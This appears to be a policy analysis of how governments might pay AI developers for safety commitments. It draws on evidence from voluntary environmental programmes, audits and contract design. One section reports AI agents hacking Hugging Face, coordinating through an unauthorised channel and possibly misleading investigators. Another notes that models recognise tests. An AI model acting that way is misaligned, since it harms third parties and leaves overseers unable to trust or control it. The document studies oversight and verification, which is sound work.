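Coglianese and Nash compared five members with five similar sites that had never applied, and found no significant difference in environmental performance. But the members, which they call "extroverts", had managers who were much keener on dealing with regulators and local groups, and those managers' bosses cared more about official recognition. In a survey of 678 sites, applicants rated recognition as a top performer much more highly than other sites did (4.19 against 3.58), but the two groups rated exemption from inspections almost the same.

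The studies show that the EPA could not demonstrate an effect, which is weaker than showing that there was none. Five pairs is a tiny sample, and the researchers had matched the sites on their compliance records, so some of the similarity came from the matching. The survey measured attitudes, not pollution. *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Rudavsky, 2010) gave a milder verdict of "mixed success".

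Performance Track ended as much for political reasons as for scientific ones. In December 2008 the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a front-page investigation that quoted Lisa Jackson calling it a "window-dressing" programme with little value. Six days later Barack Obama announced that he would nominate her to run the EPA, and in May 2009 the agency formally closed the programme. Members lost their benefits even if they had kept their promises. An AI company would have to allow for the same risk before making an expensive commitment in return for favourable treatment.

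### Larger rewards, fewer members

Performance Track's membership never reached 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 American sites that need environmental permits. Across 29 EPA programmes, Coglianese and Nash found that those offering larger rewards attracted fewer participants. The table shows this pattern in the three programmes that researchers know best.

| Programme | What joining required | Main reward | Participants |
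|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A letter promising to cut toxic releases | A certificate | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | A 29-page application and four promises | Recognition and fewer routine inspections | 547 sites at its close |
| Project XL | A negotiated agreement and a new rule for the site | Exemption from specific regulations | About 50 sites |

Coglianese and Nash call this the participation paradox. Officials who offer companies a valuable reward expect criticism from Congress and campaign groups, so they ask for more in return, and the extra demands put companies off more than the extra reward attracts them. When the EPA proposed more benefits for Performance Track members in 2005, environmental groups objected that the entry conditions were too weak, and the agency eventually made only modest changes. Joining a program can also take a lot of a company's time. Under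 Project XL, the chip maker Intel needed 100 meetings, each lasting four to six hours, to reach its agreement.

An AI programme would face the same politics but would need far fewer members. Holding a hundred meetings with each leading developer is practical when there are about five. But a refusal would matter much more, because one developer that stayed out could put pressure on all the others.

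### Safer workplaces or safer members?

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Members are exempt from routine inspections and can fly a flag. Arbel cites the programs as evidence that recognition works, because members' injury rates are about 50% below their industry averages.

That comparison cannot show what the programme achieved, because a low injury rate is a condition of entry. In an industry with ten equally large sites, five might have two injuries a year for every 100 workers and five might have six, for an average of four. Only the five safer sites could join, so members' injury rate would be 50% below the average before the programme had any effect. To measure the effect, OSHA would have to compare members with equally safe sites that had not joined, or check whether injuries fell faster at sites after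 they joined than at similar sites that did not join.

OSHA has done neither, according to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It hired the polling company Gallup to study the programme, but GAO concluded that the results were unreliable because only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. OSHA officials said they needed no further study because members' low injury rates were the best measure of success.

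The rates are also doubtful. Among the sampled members for which GAO had data, 35% had reported rates that differed from those OSHA recorded on its visits. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to check the rates against medical records. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press workers not to report injuries, so rewarding low rates can lower the reported rates without making anyone safer.

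The entry test is generous enough to admit a site whose rate is well above its industry's usual rate. Since 2003, a site has qualified if its average rate over three years is below its industry's rate in any one of those years. The petroleum industry's rate was 2.5 in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001, so a site that averaged 3.6 over those years would have passed under this rule.

Keeping the reward was even easier. In 2007, 12% of members had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. Members employed more than 885,000 people by 2008, so these deaths don't show that the sites were unusually dangerous, but OSHA's response is more worrying. It let 17 of the 30 sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one where three workers had died in separate accidents. Another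 site stayed in the top tier after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

OSHA had a reason to be lenient, because it wanted the programme to grow and gave its regional offices targets for recruiting new members. Membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, and seven of OSHA's own offices joined.

### Chemicals

The EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It measured progress from 1988, so cuts companies had made before it began counted towards its goals. Up to 40% of participants received a certificate after sending a letter that contained no reduction the EPA could quantify, and the agency did not check whether individual companies kept their commitments.

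Economists disagree about whether 33/50 reduced pollution once they account for the kind of company that joined. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that participation reduced toxic releases. In 2006, Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals because the Clean Air Act was already phasing them out, and found no reduction in several major industries. The disagreement is partly about additionality, since companies would have had to stop using those two chemicals anyway.

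Responsible Care was the chemical industry's own programme, which its American trade association made a condition of membership in the late 1980s. In 2000, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly. They concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties. Delmas and Montes-Sancho note in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2009) that some scholars think companies that had already invested in safety backed the programme partly to impose similar costs on their competitors.

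The association later required an outside body to certify members' management systems. The EPA made a similar change to Performance Track in 2004 because it had found faults in systems without independent certification. But some research questions whether certification reduces pollution much. A certificate confirms that a company has a procedure for finding and fixing problems, but the company may still fix very few of them.

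### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge offers the clearest sign that a voluntary programme can attract both real effort and empty commitments. The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set it up to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Each company chose its own target and reported its progress every year. Companies faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

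Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 electricity companies, including many that never took part. Overall, participants did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-participants. Companies that joined at the official launch did, but those that joined later did no better than those that stayed out.

The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators, were more prominent, and had closer links to the trade association. Later, companies had a different reason to sign, which was to avoid the embarrassment of staying out. Nine months after the launch, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Such a company could escape the criticism by signing, whether or not it then cut its emissions.

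The programme may not have caused all of the early joiners' progress. They had already invested more in reducing pollution, and some of those investments may have produced results only after 1995. The government had also hinted that early cuts might earn credit under a future law, which gave companies already cutting emissions a reason to sign quickly and put their efforts on record.

The scores for AI companies' White House pledges show a similar split between early and late signatories, although they measure only disclosure. Still, a government that rewards AI companies for signing should probably expect less from those that sign after their rivals.

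### Threats, checks and expulsion

No experiment has varied the design of these programmes one feature at a time, so explanations of why some worked better are partly guesswork. The conditions that seem to matter most are a believable threat of regulation, outside checks on results, and a real risk of expulsion.

The threat of legislation was strongest in Climate Challenge. The Clinton administration was considering limits on emissions with tradable permits, and the electricity industry openly wanted to show that such a law was unnecessary. The companies that felt the most pressure cut their emissions most. But if a voluntary programme persuades politicians not to legislate, its members have less reason to keep trying.

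AI companies face an uneven threat of regulation. Some state and European rules already bind the leading developers, but Arbel sees little support in Washington for mandates. If Climate Challenge is a guide, volunteers are likely to do least when nobody expects a law. Arbel also points to the nuclear industry, which created its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators adopted the same norms as rules. But nuclear operators already needed a federal licence to run a plant, whereas AI developers can train and release models without one.

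Outside checks could be thorough for AI because there are so few leading developers, but measuring results would be harder than it was for the chemical programmes. Researchers could evaluate those programmes because American law requires large users of toxic chemicals to report their releases, whether or not they joined one. AI companies publish no comparable figure, and the disasters that most worry governments may be too rare to show whether a programme works.

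Expulsion was rare even where the rules allowed it. In the 33 years to 2015, OSHA terminated only 31 sites and asked another 13 to leave because of their injury rates. Performance Track removed at most 82 of its 783 members, most often for failing to submit an annual report. An agency that measures success by membership has little reason to expel anyone, and the pressure to keep members would be greater for AI. If a programme covered five leading developers, expelling one would remove a fifth of its members and might free that company from the limits it had accepted. The government may also depend on the company's models. Its dispute with Anthropic shows that it will cut off a leading developer anyway, but it did so because the company kept a safety limit.

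## Who should check the commitment, and who should pay the checker?

A government that rewards a safety commitment should choose and pay the checker, because a checker that relies on the company for its next job has a reason to report what the company wants. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers gave some factories more independent pollution auditors and tested whether they told the truth.

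### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a full one typically cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

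Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly selected about half for a two-year trial with four changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
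- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

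The engineers also took readings at some factories that had stayed in the old system and found its audits unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. They placed 73% of factories just below the limit, when only 19% belonged there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

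In the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better firms. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

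The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because waste water became cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. An AI company that could keep its reward after a bad report would likewise have little reason to improve.

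Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Their one clue is that the pollution levels auditors reported in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the payments for accuracy began. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because something else could have changed at the same time.

They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Repeat checks would be less effective if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A government that copied only one of the four changes should therefore not expect the same results.

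Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. The regulator later required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Checking would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and standard methods for measuring pollution, whereas few organisations can examine a leading AI developer, and two competent ones may disagree about what they find. An AI checker would also need months to learn how a company works, so it would make sense to assign one for longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated industries. A second team could repeat a sample of the checks during that time.

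### Paying for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why paying a checker for each violation it finds can fail to motivate it.

In the model, every AI company must hire a private regulator, and each regulator decides whether to spend money on good tools and staff. In the main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a cheap one never does. Companies can see which kind they have, and some behave safely only when the regulator is good. Companies and regulators gradually copy their most successful peers.

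The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. Suppose a good regulator spends an extra $1m on each company it oversees and either payment is $1.2m, the same proportions as in the model. The table shows what regulators earn from companies that behave safely only if their regulator is good.

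| Regulator | Company's response | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Behaves safely | −$1m | $0.2m |
| Cheap | Behaves unsafely | $0 | $0 |

With a bounty, the good regulator deters violations so well that it has none to catch, and it loses $1m. It then cuts its spending, and the companies become unsafe again. With a vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment even if it never finds a violation, while the cheap one loses its payment. The most serious AI violations should be rare, so a checker paid only for finding them could go years without income.

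The vigilant incentive has weaknesses even in the model. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a good regulator will often miss something and lose its payment, so at this price it is better off spending less. If companies get used to behaving safely, a regulator that spends little still keeps the whole $1.2m, which tempts regulators to cut their spending until some companies take advantage.

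The model also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator misses. If it discovers only some of them, a cheap regulator keeps its payment whenever its failure stays hidden. Being good then pays only if:

payment × chance that the government discovers a miss > extra cost of being good

With a payment of $1.2m and an extra cost of $1m, the government would have to discover more than 83% of misses. With a payment of $5m, it would have to discover more than 20%. A government that pays checkers this way therefore needs either a large payment or its own way to find what they missed, such as Gujarat's repeat readings.

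### California's voluntary checkers

California first planned to reward AI developers that passed an outside check, but its final law only set up a system for approving the checkers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's many versions. In 2025, the bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. At first, a developer could have used a certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. An amended version instead offered a presumption of reasonable care that victims could challenge, a weaker protection that Ball also considered. Later amendments removed the presumption, and the final law doesn't provide for certifying models.

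Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect in January and creates a voluntary framework, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. McNerney. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for designating IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs enough experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

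An IVO's main duty to the state is to file an annual report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. This bars a developer from paying for a favourable report, but the subtler pressure that existed in Gujarat remains, because the developer still chooses its IVO. An IVO that hopes for more work next year has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around, as companies can among ESG raters. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests.

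Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the law gives them little benefit if they do. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers less reason to pressure IVOs, but also less reason to hire one. If a government later made a $10m payment depend on an IVO's report, developers would have more reason to pressure the IVO, which would still be working under the same rules.

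### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside checks of the largest developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A developer with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to report whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before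 the department saw them.

Some of the bill's provisions resemble the vigilant incentive. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The department could also order a new assessment to check an earlier finding. Unlike in Gujarat, it would not have to do this for a random share of assessments.

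The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed, except where an IVO's wilful misconduct resulted in death or serious injury. This might persuade more organisations to become IVOs, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing a licence. A department with only two or three IVOs to choose from might hesitate to revoke one's licence.

The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill would prohibit fees that depend on the result of the annual audit, but it would leave the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest largely to the department. It would also require GAO to report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

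| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | None |
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund, with a bonus for accuracy in year two | 20% of readings |
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a check | The developer, at market rates | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | Not required |
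| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Department to write the funding rules | When the department orders one |

The bill had made limited progress by early autumn. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to debate and amend it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

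The bill would stop states from imposing new outside audit and verification requirements on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the bill's targets. SB 813 might survive, because it doesn't require developers to do anything.

### What a checker can observe

A company's published documents are the easiest evidence to get, but even an independent checker needs internal records to tell whether staff follow those documents. For example, if the company promised to finish a safety test before each release, the checker can use internal records to compare the date of the results with the date of the decision to release.

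A checker can observe security controls fairly directly. It can see who has access to the model weights, try to steal them, and try again a year later. If these attempts fail, the company has kept out one skilled attacker, though a foreign intelligence service might still succeed.

Computing records are the best evidence that a company has kept a promise to pause training, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. But the company labels the jobs in those records and may leave out rented machines, so the checker should compare the records with power bills and invoices from cloud providers.

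Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as what an unexplained job was for. They can also reveal a shortfall, as people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team did. But employees may own shares in the company or fear being fired, so the checker should choose whom to interview and speak to them in private.

Testing the models gives the most direct evidence of whether safeguards work, and a checker can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's results. However, models increasingly show signs of recognising tests, which makes test scores a less reliable condition for payment.

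The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to unredacted records, systems and staff. A developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to disclose any important limits on its access. For the annual audit, the developer could also forbid copying and restrict note-taking. An auditor's notes could help a thief, so these restrictions make sense, but they would make an audit harder to repeat because a second team would have little to compare its findings with.

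### An investigation inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A checker with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have tested the prototype.

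OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

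The investigators had six days to make sense of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. That was far too much to read themselves, so they had one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture".

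noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes the investigators as saying they took no payment from OpenAI for their work, so a rule about fees would have changed nothing. They still depended on OpenAI for the logs, the offices, the computing credits and the model used to read the evidence. That dependence doesn't mean their findings were wrong, and they disclosed the main limitations. But a less cooperative company could have refused them entry or given them only part of the logs.

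Public money could remove some of this dependence. If a government paid $10m for a commitment and the computing needed to check it cost $400,000, the government could deduct that 4% from the reward and give it to a checker it had chosen. The company would then bear the cost without becoming the checker's client. The checker could also use another developer's model to read the logs, though the company might object to showing them to a rival. An openly available model running on the company's premises would avoid that problem but might miss more.

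Funding a checker would not give it access to the company. In June 2026 the European Union established a panel of 60 independent experts, and TNW reports that a third of them can together ask the European Commission to demand documents from an AI company. A government that pays for a commitment could write similar access into the contract, along with the right to stop paying if the company refuses.

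## How can a payment be designed to buy more real change?

Stricter tests can lower the cost of each real change, but they also result in fewer of them. Suppose ten companies could adopt a restriction on their AI models. Six would adopt it without payment, and the other four would need payments of $10m, $15m, $25m and $40m. If the government offers every company $25m, nine accept, and the government pays $225m for three real changes, or $75m each.

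Now suppose officials first try to reject the companies that don't need the money. They reject four of those six, but also one of the three that the payment would have changed. The government pays the remaining four companies $100m in total and gets two changes, at $50m per change.

The screen saves $125m but loses one change, so it is worth using on budget grounds only if that change is worth less than $125m to the public. If that restriction might prevent a disaster, the programme with the lower cost per change could easily be worse.

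The government could also change the size of the offer:

| Offer to each company | Companies paid | Total cost | Real changes | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | 10 | $400m | 4 | $100m |
| $25m | 9 | $225m | 3 | $75m |
| $25m, after the screen | 4 | $100m | 2 | $50m |
| $15m | 8 | $120m | 2 | $60m |
| $12.5m | 7 | $87.5m | 1 | $87.5m |

Cutting the offer from $25m to $15m lowers the cost of each real change, but cutting it further to $12.5m raises that cost, because a company that would change only if paid drops out while the six that would have changed anyway still get paid. To find the best price, officials would need to know the companies' costs, which the companies have good reason to hide.

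### Stricter conditions

A payment condition works best against paper commitments if it hurts a cheater more than an honest company. For example, a company that runs the tests it promised loses little by accepting unannounced inspections, while one that only fills in the forms could lose its reward. The condition fails if honest companies also expect it to hurt them, perhaps because they fear that inspectors will leak trade secrets. It also does not improve additionality, because a company that would have run the tests without the payment will still pass.

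A condition can improve additionality by stopping recipients from choosing what to commit. Suppose a landowner with 20 hectares of forest plans to clear four. Under an ordinary conservation contract, she can enrol the other 16, clear the four as planned and collect the full payment. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) shows how the Mexican trial closed this loophole by requiring owners to enrol all their forest. When owners could choose, they left out about half of it. Within about a year, those on the standard contract had cleared 29% of the forest they left out, but only 2% of the forest they enrolled.

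The stricter contract roughly halved clearing on the land that owners would otherwise have left out. This made it much more cost-effective, although the size of the advantage depends on an earlier estimate of what standard contracts achieve. The trial covered only 64 landowners and lasted a year, and most of the gain came from those with the most forest. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues warn that owners may be less willing to accept such terms for the usual five years.

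An AI contract could likewise cover all of a developer's models, so that the developer could not commit only the ones it never planned to release. But a developer with one very profitable product that breaks the condition would then probably decline the contract.

Adding paperwork works less well than choosing the right condition. If applying cost every company in the first example $5m, the one that needs $25m would drop out, but all six that need nothing would still apply. The government would pay $200m for two changes, or $100m each. Jack and Jayachandran show that such costs improve a programme only if they fall much more heavily on those who would have acted anyway. In their example, half of the participants are additional when joining is free. That share falls to 17% if joining costs are unrelated to the cost of conserving, rises to 56% if they are highest for those who would have conserved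 anyway, and falls to zero if they are lowest for that group.

Paperwork for AI developers would probably have the worst of these effects. A developer that already takes safety seriously has the staff and records for a long application, while one that has done little would have to start from nothing.

### Menus of contracts

A government can offer several contracts and learn something about each company's plans from the one it chooses. Mason and Plantinga (2013), in *The additionality problem with offsets*, studied this approach for landowners who know their own costs when the government doesn't. In slides published by the Farm Foundation, Plantinga describes a payment for each acre of forest combined with a lump sum that the landowner gives back. He calls the lump sum a clawback, but it works more like an entry fee than a penalty for breaking a promise.

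A simple version for AI might involve two laboratories. Without a reward, laboratory A would spend $80m a year on safety research and B would spend $20m. A 25% credit would persuade each to spend $20m more, which is worth $17.5m to the laboratory itself. (All these figures are assumptions.) An ordinary credit on all safety spending would pay A $25m and B $10m. The government could instead offer two plans:

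- The large plan pays 25% of all safety spending, minus a $19m fee.
- The small plan pays 25% of the first $40m, minus a $7m fee.

A chooses the large plan because the $6m payment leaves it $3.5m better off after the net cost of the extra research, while the small plan would give it only $3m for changing nothing. B would lose money on the large plan, so it chooses the small one, receives $3m and ends up $0.5m better off. The government pays $9m instead of $35m for the same $40m of extra research.

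The saving depends on setting the fees accurately. If A would really have spent $70m without a reward, the large plan would leave it only $1m better off, so it would choose the small plan, collect $3m and do no extra research. A company could also cheat by relabelling product work as safety research until its reported spending matched a plan.

Mason and Plantinga (2011) simulated their contracts across the United States and found that adding 50 million acres of forest would cost the government about $4bn a year less under them than under a uniform subsidy. They had data on many landowners, but their estimates were still broad. In the slides, the estimated future share of forest on Alabama's best land ranged from 1% to 49%. A government dealing with five AI developers would have far less data.

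### Auctions

In an auction, companies state the payment they would accept, and the government buys the cheapest commitments. This can stop the government from paying $25m to a company that needs only $10m. But companies that would make the commitment without payment can bid lowest. If the government bought the six cheapest commitments in the first example, it might get no change.

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays many landowners for something they would have done anyway. It spends $1.6bn–1.8bn a year paying them to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land, usually for ten years. Landowners bid for an annual rent, and officials score each bid on its price and on the environmental value of the land and the planting it offers. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) compares bidders just above the winning score with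 those just below it, who were otherwise very similar. The winners grew crops on less of their land, but the difference was only about a quarter of what it would have been if every contract had changed what the owner did, so about three in four of these winners would have left the land uncropped anyway.

Aspelund and Russo also looked at losing bidders, whose later behavior shows what they do without a contract. Those who had asked for the least money were the least likely to grow crops. This makes sense, since an owner who doesn't plan to farm a field gives up little by promising not to. The programme had tried to exclude such owners by requiring new land to have a history of crops, but a field's past was a weak guide to its owner's plans.

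Officials could improve the auction by giving more points to land whose owners would otherwise be likely to farm it, such as land with productive soil. Aspelund and Russo estimate that scoring bids this way would raise the net public benefit of each auction from $126m to about $410m. An AI auction would need a similar predictor of what developers would do without payment, and there is no obvious one. Five AI developers could also agree to bid high together, which is hardly possible for the nearly 37,000 bidders in the average conservation auction.

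### Smaller payments and later payments

Some companies would act without being paid, so a government can discount its offer, paying less than a commitment would be worth if it were certain to be additional. A discount can drive out the companies that need the money, as the $12.5m offer does in the first example. But much of the improvement that Aspelund and Russo estimate comes from a single adjustment applied to every bid, so even a crude discount can help if officials know roughly how many recipients would act anyway. Separate discounts for different kinds of work would be better, with the government paying little for tests that most developers already run and more for protection that hardly anyone buys.

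Paying after performance avoids rewarding commitments that companies don't carry out. In a tree-planting programme in Malawi that Jack and Jayachandran describe, farmers received money for each tree still alive after six months and after one, two and three years, but nothing for planting alone. A funder could similarly pay an AI company each time a safeguard passes a test, rather than when the company installs it.

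If payment comes later, the company has to trust the government to pay. The companies that lost their benefits when the EPA closed Performance Track would have reason to hesitate. The government could put the money in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it until the agreed evidence arrives. A new minister could not cancel the payment, and the company could not spend it early. Escrow fails if the conditions for release are vague, or if whoever checks the evidence wants to keep the company happy.

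### Deposits and clawbacks

Withholding payment may not be enough to stop a company from cheating, because an undetected cheat still gets paid. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if:

chance of detection × (payment + penalty) ≥ cost of keeping the promise

Suppose a promise costs a company $300m to keep and the government pays $320m for it. If the government catches a violation only half the time, the penalty must be at least $280m on top of the lost payment to remove the incentive to cheat. The government could collect this as a deposit before the contract begins, so it would not have to sue for it later.

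Landowners who break a Conservation Reserve contract must repay everything they have received, plus 25%. Aspelund and Russo examined aerial photographs of more than 1,000 fields under contract and found no sign of violations. But most of the landowners who only narrowly won contracts would have conserved their land anyway, so the program often paid for strictly enforced promises that changed little.

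A large deposit can make additionality worse. A company that planned to act anyway has little fear of losing the deposit, because it isn't tempted to break its promise. A company that must give up something valuable to comply is more likely to lose it, because circumstances may change or a checker may wrongly accuse it. If companies of the second kind stay out, a larger share of the government's money goes to companies it didn't need to pay.

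### Prizes

A prize pays for a result, so a company can't collect it by writing a policy or relabelling its costs. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, proposed a series of prizes for safer generative AI. The European Union would announce a milestone, such as a required level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach it. Other developers could then compete for the next, more ambitious milestone.

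The prizes would have to reward usefulness as well as safety, because the safest model is one that produces nothing. Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring safety by having many different people try to make a model misbehave. For usefulness, they suggest public contests such as Chatbot Arena, in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They consider both measures hard to game, but a developer could still enter a version of its model tuned to please voters.

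Rehse and colleagues also propose a way to set the reward. The EU would ask a random group of registered developers what smallest prize would make them compete and how much they would pay for advanced AI chips. It would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar prize. Developers that really need a large prize probably have expensive plans and value chips highly. A developer that exaggerated the prize it needed would therefore expect to be offered chips for more than it wanted to pay, and it might have to buy them. Rehse and colleagues accept that developers might misunderstand this method or agree on their answers in advance. Both problems would be worse in an industry with only a few leading developers.

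A prize does not solve the problem of additionality. A prize for accuracy, for example, will most likely go to a developer that is already close to the target and whose customers want accurate answers anyway. Prizes suit achievements that have little commercial value and that an outsider can test. They are a poor way to reward restraint, because a developer does not reach a milestone by choosing not to train a model.

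### Work that the reward does not measure

Rewarding a task that can be measured well can still do harm by drawing effort away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. When the employer pays more for a measured task, workers give up more pay for each hour they spend on anything else. The model can explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

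Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff. Half run standard tests, which an auditor can count, and half look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If the government pays for each test, the developer might move 20 people from the second group to the first. The auditor would report up to 40% more tests, but no figure would show the dangers missed because fewer people were looking for them. The tests would be genuine and additional, but the developer could still be less safe.

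The government can limit this by keeping the reward for each measured task small, or by paying for a separate team with its own staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise favour putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones into different jobs. The contract could also require the developer to keep up its other safety spending, but an auditor could more easily check the size of that budget than the quality of the work.

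### When overpaying is worth it

A trial in Uganda shows that a payment programme can do more good than it costs even if many recipients would have acted anyway. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, which included 1,099 forest owners in 121 villages and offered the programme in 60 villages chosen at random. Between 2011 and 2013, owners in those villages could earn $28 a year for each hectare of forest they left uncut. They had to enrol all their primary forest and were paid at the end of each year if inspectors found no clearing.

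Only 32% of the owners enrolled, mostly because the others had not heard of the programme, had not understood it or had missed the signing. After about a year and a half, satellite images showed that villages in the programme had lost 4.2% of their tree cover, compared with 9.1% in the other villages. Jayachandran and colleagues found no evidence that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land.

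About a third of owners in the villages without payments had no net loss of trees, so if the owners who enrolled were similar, about a third of them would have kept their tree cover anyway. The programme still worked because these owners were no more likely than others to enrol. Jayachandran and colleagues calculate that if the 32% who enrolled had been those least likely to cut trees, the payments would have saved no forest.

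Delaying the emission of a tonne of carbon dioxide cost an estimated $0.46, including administration, and brought an estimated $1.11 in benefits, 2.4 times the cost. That ratio depends heavily on what happened after the payments stopped. It falls to 0.8 if owners immediately cut all the trees they had spared, and rises to 14.8 if they resumed cutting at their usual rate.

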